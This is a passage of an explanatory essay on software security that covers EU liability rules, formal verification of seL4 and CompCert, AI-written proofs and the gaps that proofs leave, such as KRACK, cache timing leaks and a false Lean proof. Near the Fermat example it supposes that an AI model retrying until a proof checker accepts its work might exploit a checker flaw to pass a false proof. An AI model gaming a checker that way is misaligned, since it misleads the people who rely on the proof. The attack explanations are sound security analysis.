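The European Union is moving some of these costs back to makers. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to computer programs. The first duties for makers took effect on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains these deadlines in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

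These duties begin only when a maker knows of an attack, so they don't require anyone to search for flaws. The reports go to authorities rather than the public, so buyers still can't easily compare products.

The Act's main requirements could change more. As adopted in 2024, they apply from 11 December 2027. Makers may then sell only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must test them regularly and provide security updates. If the Act didn't require tests, makers would have an incentive not to look for vulnerabilities, because the ban covers only known ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

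The revised Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for injury, damage to their property or the loss of private data without proving that the maker was negligent. An attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the maker owes, and the maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so as of early December nobody could have claimed under it.

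The directive leaves out much of the damage that attacks cause, because businesses can't claim under it and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also exempts free software developed outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for the result. A carmaker that uses curl would therefore have a new reason to help pay for curl's security, though it might buy insurance instead.

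Makers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Cheap AI search should make this defence harder to use, because makers will struggle to call a flaw undiscoverable if a widely available model finds it for a few hundred dollars.

Even partial liability can have a large effect. If the maker in the example had to pay a quarter of users' losses, each flaw it removed would save it $110,000, and it would stop searching after finding 67 flaws instead of 28. Making the search ten times cheaper raised that number only to 61.

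Of the 72 flaws that the maker originally left in, 58 remained only because users bore most of the loss. Flaws like these are inevitable only if the maker's incentives stay the same, and courts, legislators and large customers can change those incentives. The other 14 remained because searching for them cost too much, and AI is lowering that cost.

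## Prove a system correct, as with seL4 and CompCert

A proof rules out every flaw that would break the specification, however rare, instead of removing flaws one at a time as a search does. The effort a proof takes depends mainly on the size and structure of the code. For decades, proofs took so much effort that hardly anyone produced them. The teams behind the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler did, and people have since tested and attacked both systems for years.

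### From a specification to a checked proof

Formal verification takes four steps. Engineers write a specification, translate the program into a mathematical model, prove that the model never does anything the specification forbids, and run a small program that checks the proof. The loop in read_name that copies the name is short enough to show the proof itself:

```
copy_name(source, n, name):
    precondition:   n ≤ 64, and source holds at least n bytes
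    i = 0
    while i < n:
        invariant:  i ≤ n, and the first i bytes of name match source
        name[i] = source[i]
        i = i + 1
    postcondition:  the first n bytes of name match source
```

The precondition must be true before the function starts, and whoever calls the function has to guarantee it. The postcondition must be true when the function ends. The invariant connects the two, because it is true every time the program tests whether i < n:

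1. At the start i is 0, so there are no bytes to compare and the invariant is true.
2. Suppose the invariant is true and i is less than n. The function copies the byte at position i and adds one to i. The first i bytes match again, and i is still at most n.
3. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since i is at most n, it must equal n, so the first n bytes match.

The precondition n ≤ 64 keeps every write inside name, and the loop has to end because n − i falls by one on each pass.

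This argument still fails if the two areas of memory overlap, because a write to name can then destroy a byte of source before the function copies it. A proof checker would reject step 2 until the programmer added a precondition that the areas don't overlap. The programmer would then have to prove that every call meets all the preconditions, which is why read_name must check n before it copies anything.

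For a whole system, engineers usually prove refinement. One description of a system refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows. In seL4, for example, the scheduler decides which thread (a sequence of instructions that the kernel can run or pause separately) runs next. Its most abstract description allows it to pick any thread that is ready to run, or to leave the processor idle. A more detailed description picks the ready thread with the highest priority, and the C code does this with linked lists and pointers. Suppose threads A and B are ready and C is waiting for data. The abstract description allows the code to pick A, pick B or idle, so picking B is correct. If a mistake in the lists made the code pick C, the proof would fail because the abstract description doesn't allow that step.

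To cover every situation, engineers define a relation R that links each state of the code, s, to matching states of the specification, σ. They then prove one statement about every possible step:

```
if    R links s to σ, and the code can move from s to s′
then  the specification can move from σ to some σ′, and R links s′ to σ′
```

If the code and the specification start in linked states, they remain linked after every step, so every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows. Computer scientists call this method forward simulation.

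Nobody has to trust the person or program that finds a proof, because the checker verifies every step. The checker is part of the trusted computing base, so its developers keep it small. Several teams have written independent checkers for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and a presentation by the Lean project notes that any disagreement between them exposes a bug. Unfinished proofs are also easy to spot. In Isabelle, the tool that seL4's developers used, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. The developers removed the last "sorry" from their main proof on 29 July 2009, according to the project's history.

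### What seL4's developers proved

A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can defeat every protection built on top. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves files, networking and nearly all device drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They proved that the C code refines a detailed design of 13,000 lines, which in turn refines an abstract specification of 4,900 lines. Together these proofs establish functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

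The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they control, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. No such program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers. In 2009 the proof assumed, among other things, that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware worked correctly.

Most of the effort went into more than 150 invariants, which must stay true whatever the kernel does. For instance, deleting an object is safe only if the kernel will never again follow a pointer to it. Curl's most serious flaw of 2026 broke this rule. seL4's developers proved a chain of invariants about how objects refer to each other, which imply that one quick check before deletion is enough.

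Student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in the kernel before the team started verifying the C code in earnest. Verification revealed another 144. Many were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the design, but a large number could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to mean that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for zero. Specialists working from a design that they had already verified still made at least 160 mistakes in 8,700 lines. This doesn't mean that proof finds nine times as many defects as testing, because nobody had searched the kernel as hard as people now search curl.

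Later proofs covered more than functional correctness. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe several of them:

- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn another program's data without authorisation, except possibly through differences in timing, which the proof leaves out.
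- Compiled code: the machine code does what the C code means. The team proves this for the compiler's actual output, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* shows how a designer can use these results. In its example, a device connects to several networks that must stay separate. A large, untrusted copy of Linux passes the data along but can access only one network, which a small manager selects. Because the kernel enforces the access rules, the designer has to verify the manager but not Linux.

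The guarantees depend on the processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists all of these properties for 64-bit RISC-V and the older 32-bit Arm processors, but only functional correctness for x86-64, the usual type in PCs. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, wrote in *seL4* in March that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm should be ready by the middle of the year. Heiser added that the proofs still applied only to a single processor core, and that the team was working on a version for several.

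According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, although people have found some in unverified parts and configurations. Heiser cites a rule of thumb that ordinary software has one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, so a kernel of this size would have 10 to 30. The developers have an interest in a clean record, but the code and proofs are public, and anyone who found such a defect would become well known for it.

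The kernel is also fast. A microkernel's speed depends most on how quickly it passes messages between programs. seL4 took 224 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code. The team had not yet verified the optimised path behind the 224-cycle figure, but they later verified such a path at 227 cycles.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which roughly nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. It ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and has since grown to well over a million. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take only six person-years. Programming would bring the total to eight, twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel of the same size without a proof.

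### CompCert and six years of random programs

A compiler's specification is much shorter than a kernel's, because the source program already defines what the compiled code should do. CompCert's main theorem, called semantic preservation, is that if a C program has a defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the machine code behaves in a way that the C program allows. This is refinement again, with the C program as the specification. The theorem doesn't cover programs without a defined meaning, such as the original read_name, because C doesn't define what happens when a program writes outside its memory.

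CompCert translates a program in more than ten passes, each making one kind of change. Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, proved each pass separately and combined the proofs, which works because a refinement of a refinement is also a refinement of the original. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the whole effort at three person-years and 42,000 lines of code and proof. CompCert's compiled programs ran 12% slower than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, at GCC's usual level of optimisation.

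Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ten other compilers. They built a tool called Csmith, which writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. This is difficult because the programs must not depend on any of the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined or the 52 that it leaves to the compiler. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, they examined it for a bug.

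"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently turned others into code that gave wrong results. This was initially true of CompCert too. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in the front end, the part that reads the C program, which Leroy had not yet verified. In one, CompCert compared −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1 and concluded that −1 was larger. Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected those instructions, so they never produced a faulty program.

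Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors in the new version. They had never found any in its verified middle passes, though they found many in those of the other compilers.

Testing also greatly improved the other compilers. Version 2.6 of the LLVM compiler produced wrong code for about 0.25% of a million random programs. Two versions later, after developers had fixed many of the reported bugs, the rate was 0.0002%. By this measure, a well-tested compiler had come close to a verified one. But Csmith couldn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or several other common features, so these results don't show how often LLVM compiled such programs incorrectly. CompCert's proof covers every program in the part of C that the compiler accepts.

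### Attacking aircraft that ran seL4

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested verified software against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017. One team of researchers, the "blue team", rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. A "red team" with the source code and all the design documents tried to break in. It could not touch the aircraft, because DARPA was most concerned about remote attacks that could hit many vehicles at once.

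Fisher and colleagues, who include managers of the programme, describe three rounds for the aircraft:

| Stage | What the red team attacked | What it got | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Original software | Six weeks, all source code | Took control of the quadcopter in flight |
| End of phase 1 | Quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of rewritten code | Six weeks, all source code | Could not break in |
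| End of phase 2 | Quadcopter and helicopter with seL4 on one computer | The same, plus full control of a Linux system on board | Destroyed a camera application but could not affect the flight |

In the last round, the mission computer ran two separate compartments, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux with its camera software. The red team could run any program it liked in the Linux compartment, as a real attacker could after gaining full control of Linux. Under seL4's integrity theorem, this shouldn't help an attacker reach the other compartment, and it didn't. According to DARPA (2025), the red team attacked the helicopter again at the end of the programme, this time in the air with two test pilots on board, and failed again.

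DARPA adds that nobody has ever successfully hacked the system. In Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), the red team credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many kinds of attack, but reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One air vehicle could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it inside, because the specification didn't match what its designers wanted. The vehicles' communications also had weaknesses, most of which the programme had decided not to address. These findings are consistent with seL4's theorems but contradict a general claim that the aircraft had become unhackable.

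The programme also couldn't show how much of the improvement came from proof, because the researchers had simultaneously added authentication, moved to languages that prevent memory errors, and split the software into compartments. No red team attacked an equally careful redesign with an unverified kernel. Still, the compartments depend on the kernel, and a single flaw in an unverified kernel could have let an attacker escape the Linux compartment.

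DARPA later brought a drone with this software to the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference and invited visitors to steal it, but nobody managed to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* explains that attackers had hijacked a conventional version by getting in through its camera, replacing the encryption keys for its radio link, and flying it back to their own base.

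### Why most software had no proof

seL4 and CompCert were unusually good candidates. Both are small, and both have a purpose that their developers could state precisely. Most programs are harder in at least one of these respects.

The effort of verification grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification, according to Heiser. Curl has about 21 times as much code as seL4 had in 2009. The seL4-specific proof took 11 person-years. If curl's specification were also 21 times as long as seL4's, its proof would take about 450 times as much work, or nearly 5,000 person-years. Splitting curl into 21 equal parts, each with its own specification, would reduce this to about 230 person-years. But real programs don't divide so evenly, and the parts would need extra specifications for how they interact. Heiser says seL4 could hardly be divided, because its functions depend on each other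 so closely.

Changing a verified system also takes a lot of work, and the amount of new code is a poor guide to how much. When seL4's developers added a system call that combined several existing ones, they needed less than a week to update the proof. Adding a new kind of single-use permission changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on. A project such as curl, which fixed more than six bugs a day this autumn, could not have made many changes of that kind, though it would have had fewer bugs to fix if it had been verified.

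Fisher and colleagues thought in 2017 that nobody would ever verify all software this thoroughly, and that most software didn't need it. They recommended verifying the parts that can protect everything else, such as kernels, compilers and sandboxes. The research browser Quark used this approach. Its developers verified a small core that controls what the rest of the browser may do. This took half a person-year and 5,500 lines of code and proof. Quark ran popular websites with 24% more overhead than the unverified browser engine it was built around.

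Experts in formal methods were also scarce. One estimate from 2006 put their number at fewer than 5,000 worldwide, so even a company that could afford a proof might have had to wait for someone to write it.

### What AI-written proofs cost

AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any faulty proof and the model can try again. Soon after Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many difficult proof steps on its own but needed an expert as a "project manager". Galois, which specialises in formal methods, wrote much of the quadcopter's software for HACMS.

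The results became much stronger in 2026. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's blog post from July, describes a decoder for the Zstandard compression format, written in Lean. The programmer wanted a proof that a function always builds a correct decoding table, with the right size, the right number of entries for each symbol, and exactly one way to get from each symbol to each possible next state. Several language models proved this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the monthly allowance on a $20 subscription. But they had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about, and the decoder runs ten times slower than the standard one.

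An AI also converted zlib, a widely used C library for compression, to Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original if the file is within a size limit. The Lean project states the theorem in four lines. Compression is easy to specify because the decompressor only has to undo what the compressor did. But the theorem covers only files that this compressor made, and an attacker can send any file.

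Larger projects still needed people. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new ideas. Reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

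Writing code was getting cheaper even faster. In February, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), pointed out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Anthropic's agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000. He wrote that AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct and that nobody was trying.

By September, AI agents had verified an operating-system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a small teaching kernel from MIT. The researchers had Claude agents prove properties of the compiled kernel, using a formal model of the RISC-V processor. The agents ran for 2,153 hours, about one person's working year, and made about half a million calls to tools such as the proof checker. The researchers paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions and also rented several cloud computers.

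If a person-year costs $150,000, the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4 would cost $1.65 million, or 550 times the price of the AI subscription. That comparison favors AI too much because it leaves out the time of the researchers, who gave the agents thousands of prompts. A flat subscription may also cost less than the computing it pays for. The agents read 174 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), nearly all of them from a cheap cache of earlier text. Even at ten cents per million, that would come to $17,400. Also, xv6 is a teaching system with a different specification and no record of use comparable to seL4's. Still, if the true cost were 20 times the subscription price, it would be far below what any earlier verified kernel cost.

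Proving everyday code correct is also getting easier. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested language models on real problems from software projects and used Nagini, a verifier for Python, to check the proofs. An average attempt used about 200,000 input tokens without any formal help and 438,000 when the model had to do the whole formal task. The formal work therefore roughly doubled the text the model had to read, whereas seL4's proof took nine times as long as its design and code, or five times excluding work on the reusable tools. However, the tasks were repairs to existing programs, and proving one repair correct is much easier than proving a whole kernel correct.

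AI may also weaken the objection about change. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying it in Lean while engineers keep optimising the code for new processors. Son Ho, who works on the project, said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Nobody has yet shown that verification can keep pace for a program as large and varied as a browser. The ImperialViolet post warns that proof effort might grow so quickly with program size that even the best models can't keep up.

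Cheaper proofs matter for the maker with 100 flaws, who stopped searching after finding 28. That search saved the maker $107,000, after subtracting the cost of finding and fixing those flaws. A proof that excluded all 100 would avoid $1 million in expected losses and require $300,000 in fixes, so the maker would prefer it to a search if the proof itself cost less than $593,000, or about four person-years at $150,000 each. A proof could cost several times as much as xv6's and still be well under that limit, but seL4's cost far more.

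AI also makes searching cheaper. If searching costs a tenth as much as it did originally, the maker finds 61 flaws and saves $326,000, so a proof is the better choice only if it costs less than $374,000. A maker may therefore keep searching even as proofs become affordable, especially if it has no specification to prove the system against.

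## Check what a proof leaves out

A proof excludes flaws only within what it covers, so an attacker facing a verified system will look everywhere else. Anyone judging the system can look for the same gaps by asking four questions:

1. Is the specification what people wanted?
2. Do the proof's assumptions hold where people use the system?
3. Is the trusted computing base sound?
4. What unverified code runs beside the verified part?

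### The search for flaws in lean-zip

In April 2026 a programmer used Claude to attack lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib that AI agents had written and formally verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the programmer first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library. Claude might have given up early if it had known the code came with proofs.

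Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six of the program's functions, such as decompressing data and extracting ZIP archives. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 attack files based on known flaws in zlib. The search uncovered two flaws but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 and uses the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2^64 − 1, and anything larger starts again from zero. If a ZIP file claims to hold 2^64 − 1 bytes of compressed data, the sum goes wrong:

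```
(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which the computer stores as 23
```

The runtime reserves about 23 bytes, and the program then reads data from the file into memory past the end of them. A 156-byte file is enough to trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the flaw, so it could affect other programs too.

The other flaw was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. If a header gives a size of several exabytes, the parser requests that much memory and the program crashes. The usual unzip program first compares the size in the header with the size of the file. No theorem covered the archive parser, although the programmer at first believed that all the code under attack was verified.

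If the parser had made the check that the programmer of read_name forgot, comparing the claimed length with the file's real size, a ZIP file could not have triggered either flaw in lean-zip. The runtime flaw could still have affected other programs.

If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would put the rate of memory errors in lean-zip's own code below about 1 in 35 million for inputs of this kind. But much of this safety comes from the language, because Lean normally prevents a program from accessing memory outside its arrays, even in code without theorems. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the value of the proof.

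### Is the specification what people wanted?

In 2005 researchers proved that WPA2, for many years the main security standard for Wi-Fi, keeps its encryption keys secret. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens, two researchers in Belgium, found a way to read WPA2 traffic without learning the key. They attacked the handshake, the four messages with which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key:

1. The device and the access point exchange random numbers, and each combines them with a shared secret to calculate the key.
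2. The access point's third message tells the device to start using the key. The device installs it, sets a packet counter to its starting value and confirms with the fourth message.
3. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the access point repeats the third message. The device then installs the same key again and resets the counter.
4. An attacker who blocks the confirmation can therefore force a reset after the device has begun to send data.

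WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bytes that depends on the key and the counter. After a reset, the device uses the same stream again. If it encrypts packets m₁ and m₂ with the same stream, s, an attacker can cancel the stream out:

```
c₁ = m₁ ⊕ s
c₂ = m₂ ⊕ s
c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂
```

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker who can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard request, can calculate m₂.

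*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that the handshake and the encryption each had a security proof, but nobody had proved that they were secure together. The 2005 theorem is still true. Vanhoef explained in a talk to the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry body, that "proven as secure" had meant only that the negotiated key stays secret.

According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a cryptographer's blog post, the standard also gave programmers no formal description of the handshake's states, and its scattered pseudocode led to the vulnerable behaviour. Android 6 had a worse fault, installing an all-zero key when it received the third message again.

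The early formal work was still useful. According to Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, it exposed a problem in a draft of WPA2 and so improved the standard. After the attack, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, bypassed them in 2018, and proposed better ones. In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. With the improved countermeasures in the model, the researchers proved that the keys stay secret and that the attacks no longer work. A later proof can thus cover what an earlier one left out, but in this case someone had to find the attack first.

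A reviewer can sometimes find what a proof leaves out by damaging the program on purpose. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did this with IronFleet, a verified system that keeps copies of the same data on several computers. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet had code to ignore the second copy. They disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If a bank had used the damaged version, one order to add $100 to an account could have added $200.

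IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property, and they added a code comment saying so. The same test works on any verified program with public source code. If the proof still passes after a reviewer removes some code, the specification doesn't require what that code did. The test can't reveal a protection that nobody thought to write, such as a rule against reinstalling a key.

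seL4 has a gap of this kind too. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page about the kernel's original proof, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Programmers learn what seL4 does from an English manual, whereas the proof concerns the abstract specification. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that nobody has yet proved that the specification does everything the manual describes. For example, a program that asks for a waiting signal expects the kernel to deliver it and leave the program's other data alone. Sison's team has almost finished proofs for a few such calls.

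### Do the assumptions hold in use?

Some assumptions in seL4's proof depend on how the owner sets up the machine. A network card, for example, may be able to write to memory without going through the processor, and the proof holds only if no such device overwrites the kernel. seL4's developers say that anyone using such a device must verify its driver for the proof to still apply. An owner who doesn't can lose the guarantee even if the kernel is unchanged.

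Other assumptions can fail on millions of machines at once. In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit how processors save time. A modern processor often runs instructions before checking whether they should run, and discards the results if they shouldn't have. The discarded work still changes the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Meltdown used these changes to read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors. Spectre made another program run instructions it shouldn't, which left traces of that program's secret data in the cache.

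Nothing in seL4's formal model of the hardware behaves this way. The attacks didn't refute a theorem, because the confidentiality proof leaves out timing and had never covered Intel's processors. But an owner who had heard only that the kernel was proved secure wouldn't have known about those limits. seL4's developers added a defence against Meltdown as soon as they learned of it. Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* says the group's researchers had already been warning about leaks through shared caches.

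Such a leak doesn't even require speculation. Suppose program T knows a secret and program S must not learn it. The kernel gives them separate memory, but they take turns on one processor and share its cache:

1. S fills the cache with its own data.
2. T runs and reads one of 64 memory locations, chosen according to part of the secret. This pushes some of S's data out of one part of the cache.
3. S runs again and times how long it takes to read each piece of its data. The slow piece shows which location T chose.

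A choice among 64 locations carries six bits, so S could receive a 256-bit key in 43 rounds. At a thousand rounds a second, without interference from other programs, the transfer would take less than a twentieth of a second.

In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Yarom and colleagues proposed a way to stop these leaks. They considered memory separation "a solved problem", thanks partly to seL4, but timing an unsolved one. Their kernel gives each program its own part of the large caches. When it switches programs, it clears the small caches that it can't divide. It then waits until a fixed time to start the next program, because how long the clearing takes could reveal what the last program did.

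The method worked in tests, but only as far as the hardware allowed. Sison reports that the Intel-type and Arm processors in the study had no instruction for clearing many of the small memories involved. Researchers at ETH Zürich and Sison's group have since built a RISC-V processor with the missing instructions. But dividing the cache wastes some memory, and time protection doesn't suit desktop computers, where programs start and stop constantly.

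Proving that seL4 prevents timing leaks has been slower, and the proof is still unfinished almost nine years after Spectre. In 2023, *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* gave a machine-checked definition of time protection and proved it for a generic model of an operating system. The work on seL4 itself stopped when funding ran out and restarted in 2025, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*. By September 2026 the team had given up its original approach, which required the specification to record every memory address the kernel touches. Recording them broke many existing proofs, which had assumed that nothing changed at those points, and Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, counted more than 685 breakages still to repair.

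### Is the trusted computing base sound?

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. Anthropic's genuine version runs to 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault wasn't in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. It was in the compiled version of a function that cuts a piece out of a text, which disagreed with the function's logical definition:

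1. The false proof asks for one byte of a text, starting at an astronomically large position.
2. By the logical definition, the result is empty, and Lean can prove this by ordinary evaluation.
3. The compiled function returns the whole text instead. A command called native_decide makes Lean run the compiled function and accept its result as a fact.
4. Lean now has proofs that the result is empty and that it isn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

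Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the bug within about three hours and the remaining disagreement within five days. Users could also have protected themselves by having Lean list every axiom this proof depended on. The list included an extra axiom that native_decide had added.

Independent checkers such as lean4lean provide a second defence by rechecking a finished proof using only the rules of the logic. Since they don't run the compiled function, they treat its result as an unproved axiom, which the user can refuse. They would also help if Lean's own kernel had a fault, because a false proof would have to pass two programs written by different people. The two programs could still share a mistake, as happened among the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment. These precautions matter more when AI writes the proofs, because a model that keeps trying until the checker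 accepts its work might stumble on a flaw that lets a false proof through.

No proof checker would have found the overflow in the Lean runtime, because the runtime isn't part of the proof. The scripts around a checker can also fail. Fonseca and colleagues found two bugs in IronFleet's tools that could let the tools accept incorrect programs. One of the bugs appeared when the tools received a signal from the operating system.

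seL4's developers think people worry too much about the checker, since wrong assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble. The cases here mostly support them. Nobody needed a fault in a proof checker to break WPA2, crash lean-zip or leak data through a cache.

### What unverified code runs beside the verified part?

Verified code usually reaches the network and the disk through a thin layer of unverified code, which programmers call a shim. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet and two similar systems, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

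| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol logic | 0 | – |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Shim layer | 11 | A crash while Verdi was saving its data could destroy the only copy |

One of Verdi's bugs was a vulnerability. The shim used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not stop a client from putting those characters inside a command, so a client could hide a second command in a request to read a value. The server would carry out both, and each later reply then answered the wrong request.

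Another bug came from code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each entry it had to send to a server that had fallen behind. With more than 500,000 entries, it ran out of memory and crashed the leading server. The proof was correct about the function's result but didn't cover how much memory it would need.

The empty first row is the best result for verification, because protocols like these are notoriously hard to write correctly, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature unverified systems. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no bugs in its shim. But all three systems were research prototypes, and the search concentrated on their code and specifications, so it may have missed problems elsewhere in the trusted computing base.

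The components with the bugs usually had only a few hundred lines of code, while the whole systems had between 20,000 and 54,000. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that concentrates on these components, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Testing them is much less work than testing everything, though developers first have to notice which parts no proof covers. Csmith's results for CompCert and the crash in lean-zip's parser are further reasons to start with the unverified parts.

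### Objections of principle

Some critics think no amount of auditing can make proofs of programs trustworthy. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read its proof, use it and connect it with other results, and that nobody would do this with a tedious 20,000-line proof about a program. They also expected real programs to be too large and changeable to verify, and predicted that the verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

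seL4 and CompCert proved the prediction wrong. Their users don't need to read the proofs, because a machine checks them, and can spend their effort on the much shorter theorems and assumptions. Another of De Millo and colleagues' arguments has lasted better. People's requirements begin as informal wishes, so someone has to translate them into a formal specification, and no proof can show that the translation is right. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, had more than 3,000 pay rates.

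The computer scientist Leslie Lamport thought that *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. In a note on his reply, *Letter to the Editor*, he objects that the paper left readers to choose between ignoring verification and believing in an unrealistic form of it.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and only experience can show how it behaves. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field promised any such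 guarantee. Fetzer answered that he objected to pursuing verification in the false belief that it could provide one, so the two sides largely agreed that verification cannot guarantee how a program will perform.

Fetzer's argument also applies to bridges and satellite orbits. Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), replied that all applied mathematics concerns a model, and that we trust a model when we have good evidence that it fits. That evidence is better than usual for computers. Barwise was more worried about the people and surroundings of a computer system, because many failures come from situations its designers never imagined. He thought a user was much harder to model than the solar system.

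*Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, October 2026) updates both objections. In its first example, only doctors who are US citizens may see certain medical records, but a program also lets in nurse practitioners. If nobody has written the rule down, neither a person nor an AI can discover the mistake from the code. The second example is a function proven to do no harm if its input is safe. A program passes it data downloaded from a trusted website. If an attacker has taken over the website, the input may not be safe, and the guarantee no longer applies.

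The medical records example is more serious because no verifier can detect that a rule about nurse practitioners is missing if the rule exists only in the hospital's policy. In the website example, a verifier that checked the whole program would reject the call, just as it would reject a call to copy_name without a length check. The programmer would have to check the data, process it in a sandbox or write down the assumption that the website is always honest, which would give a reviewer one doubtful line to examine.

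Saxe also argues that modern software depends on programs at many organisations that don't share their code, so nobody can verify the whole. A proof can partly get around this by assuming the other programs might do anything, as seL4's proof does with user programs. It can then show that those programs do no damage, but not that they work correctly.

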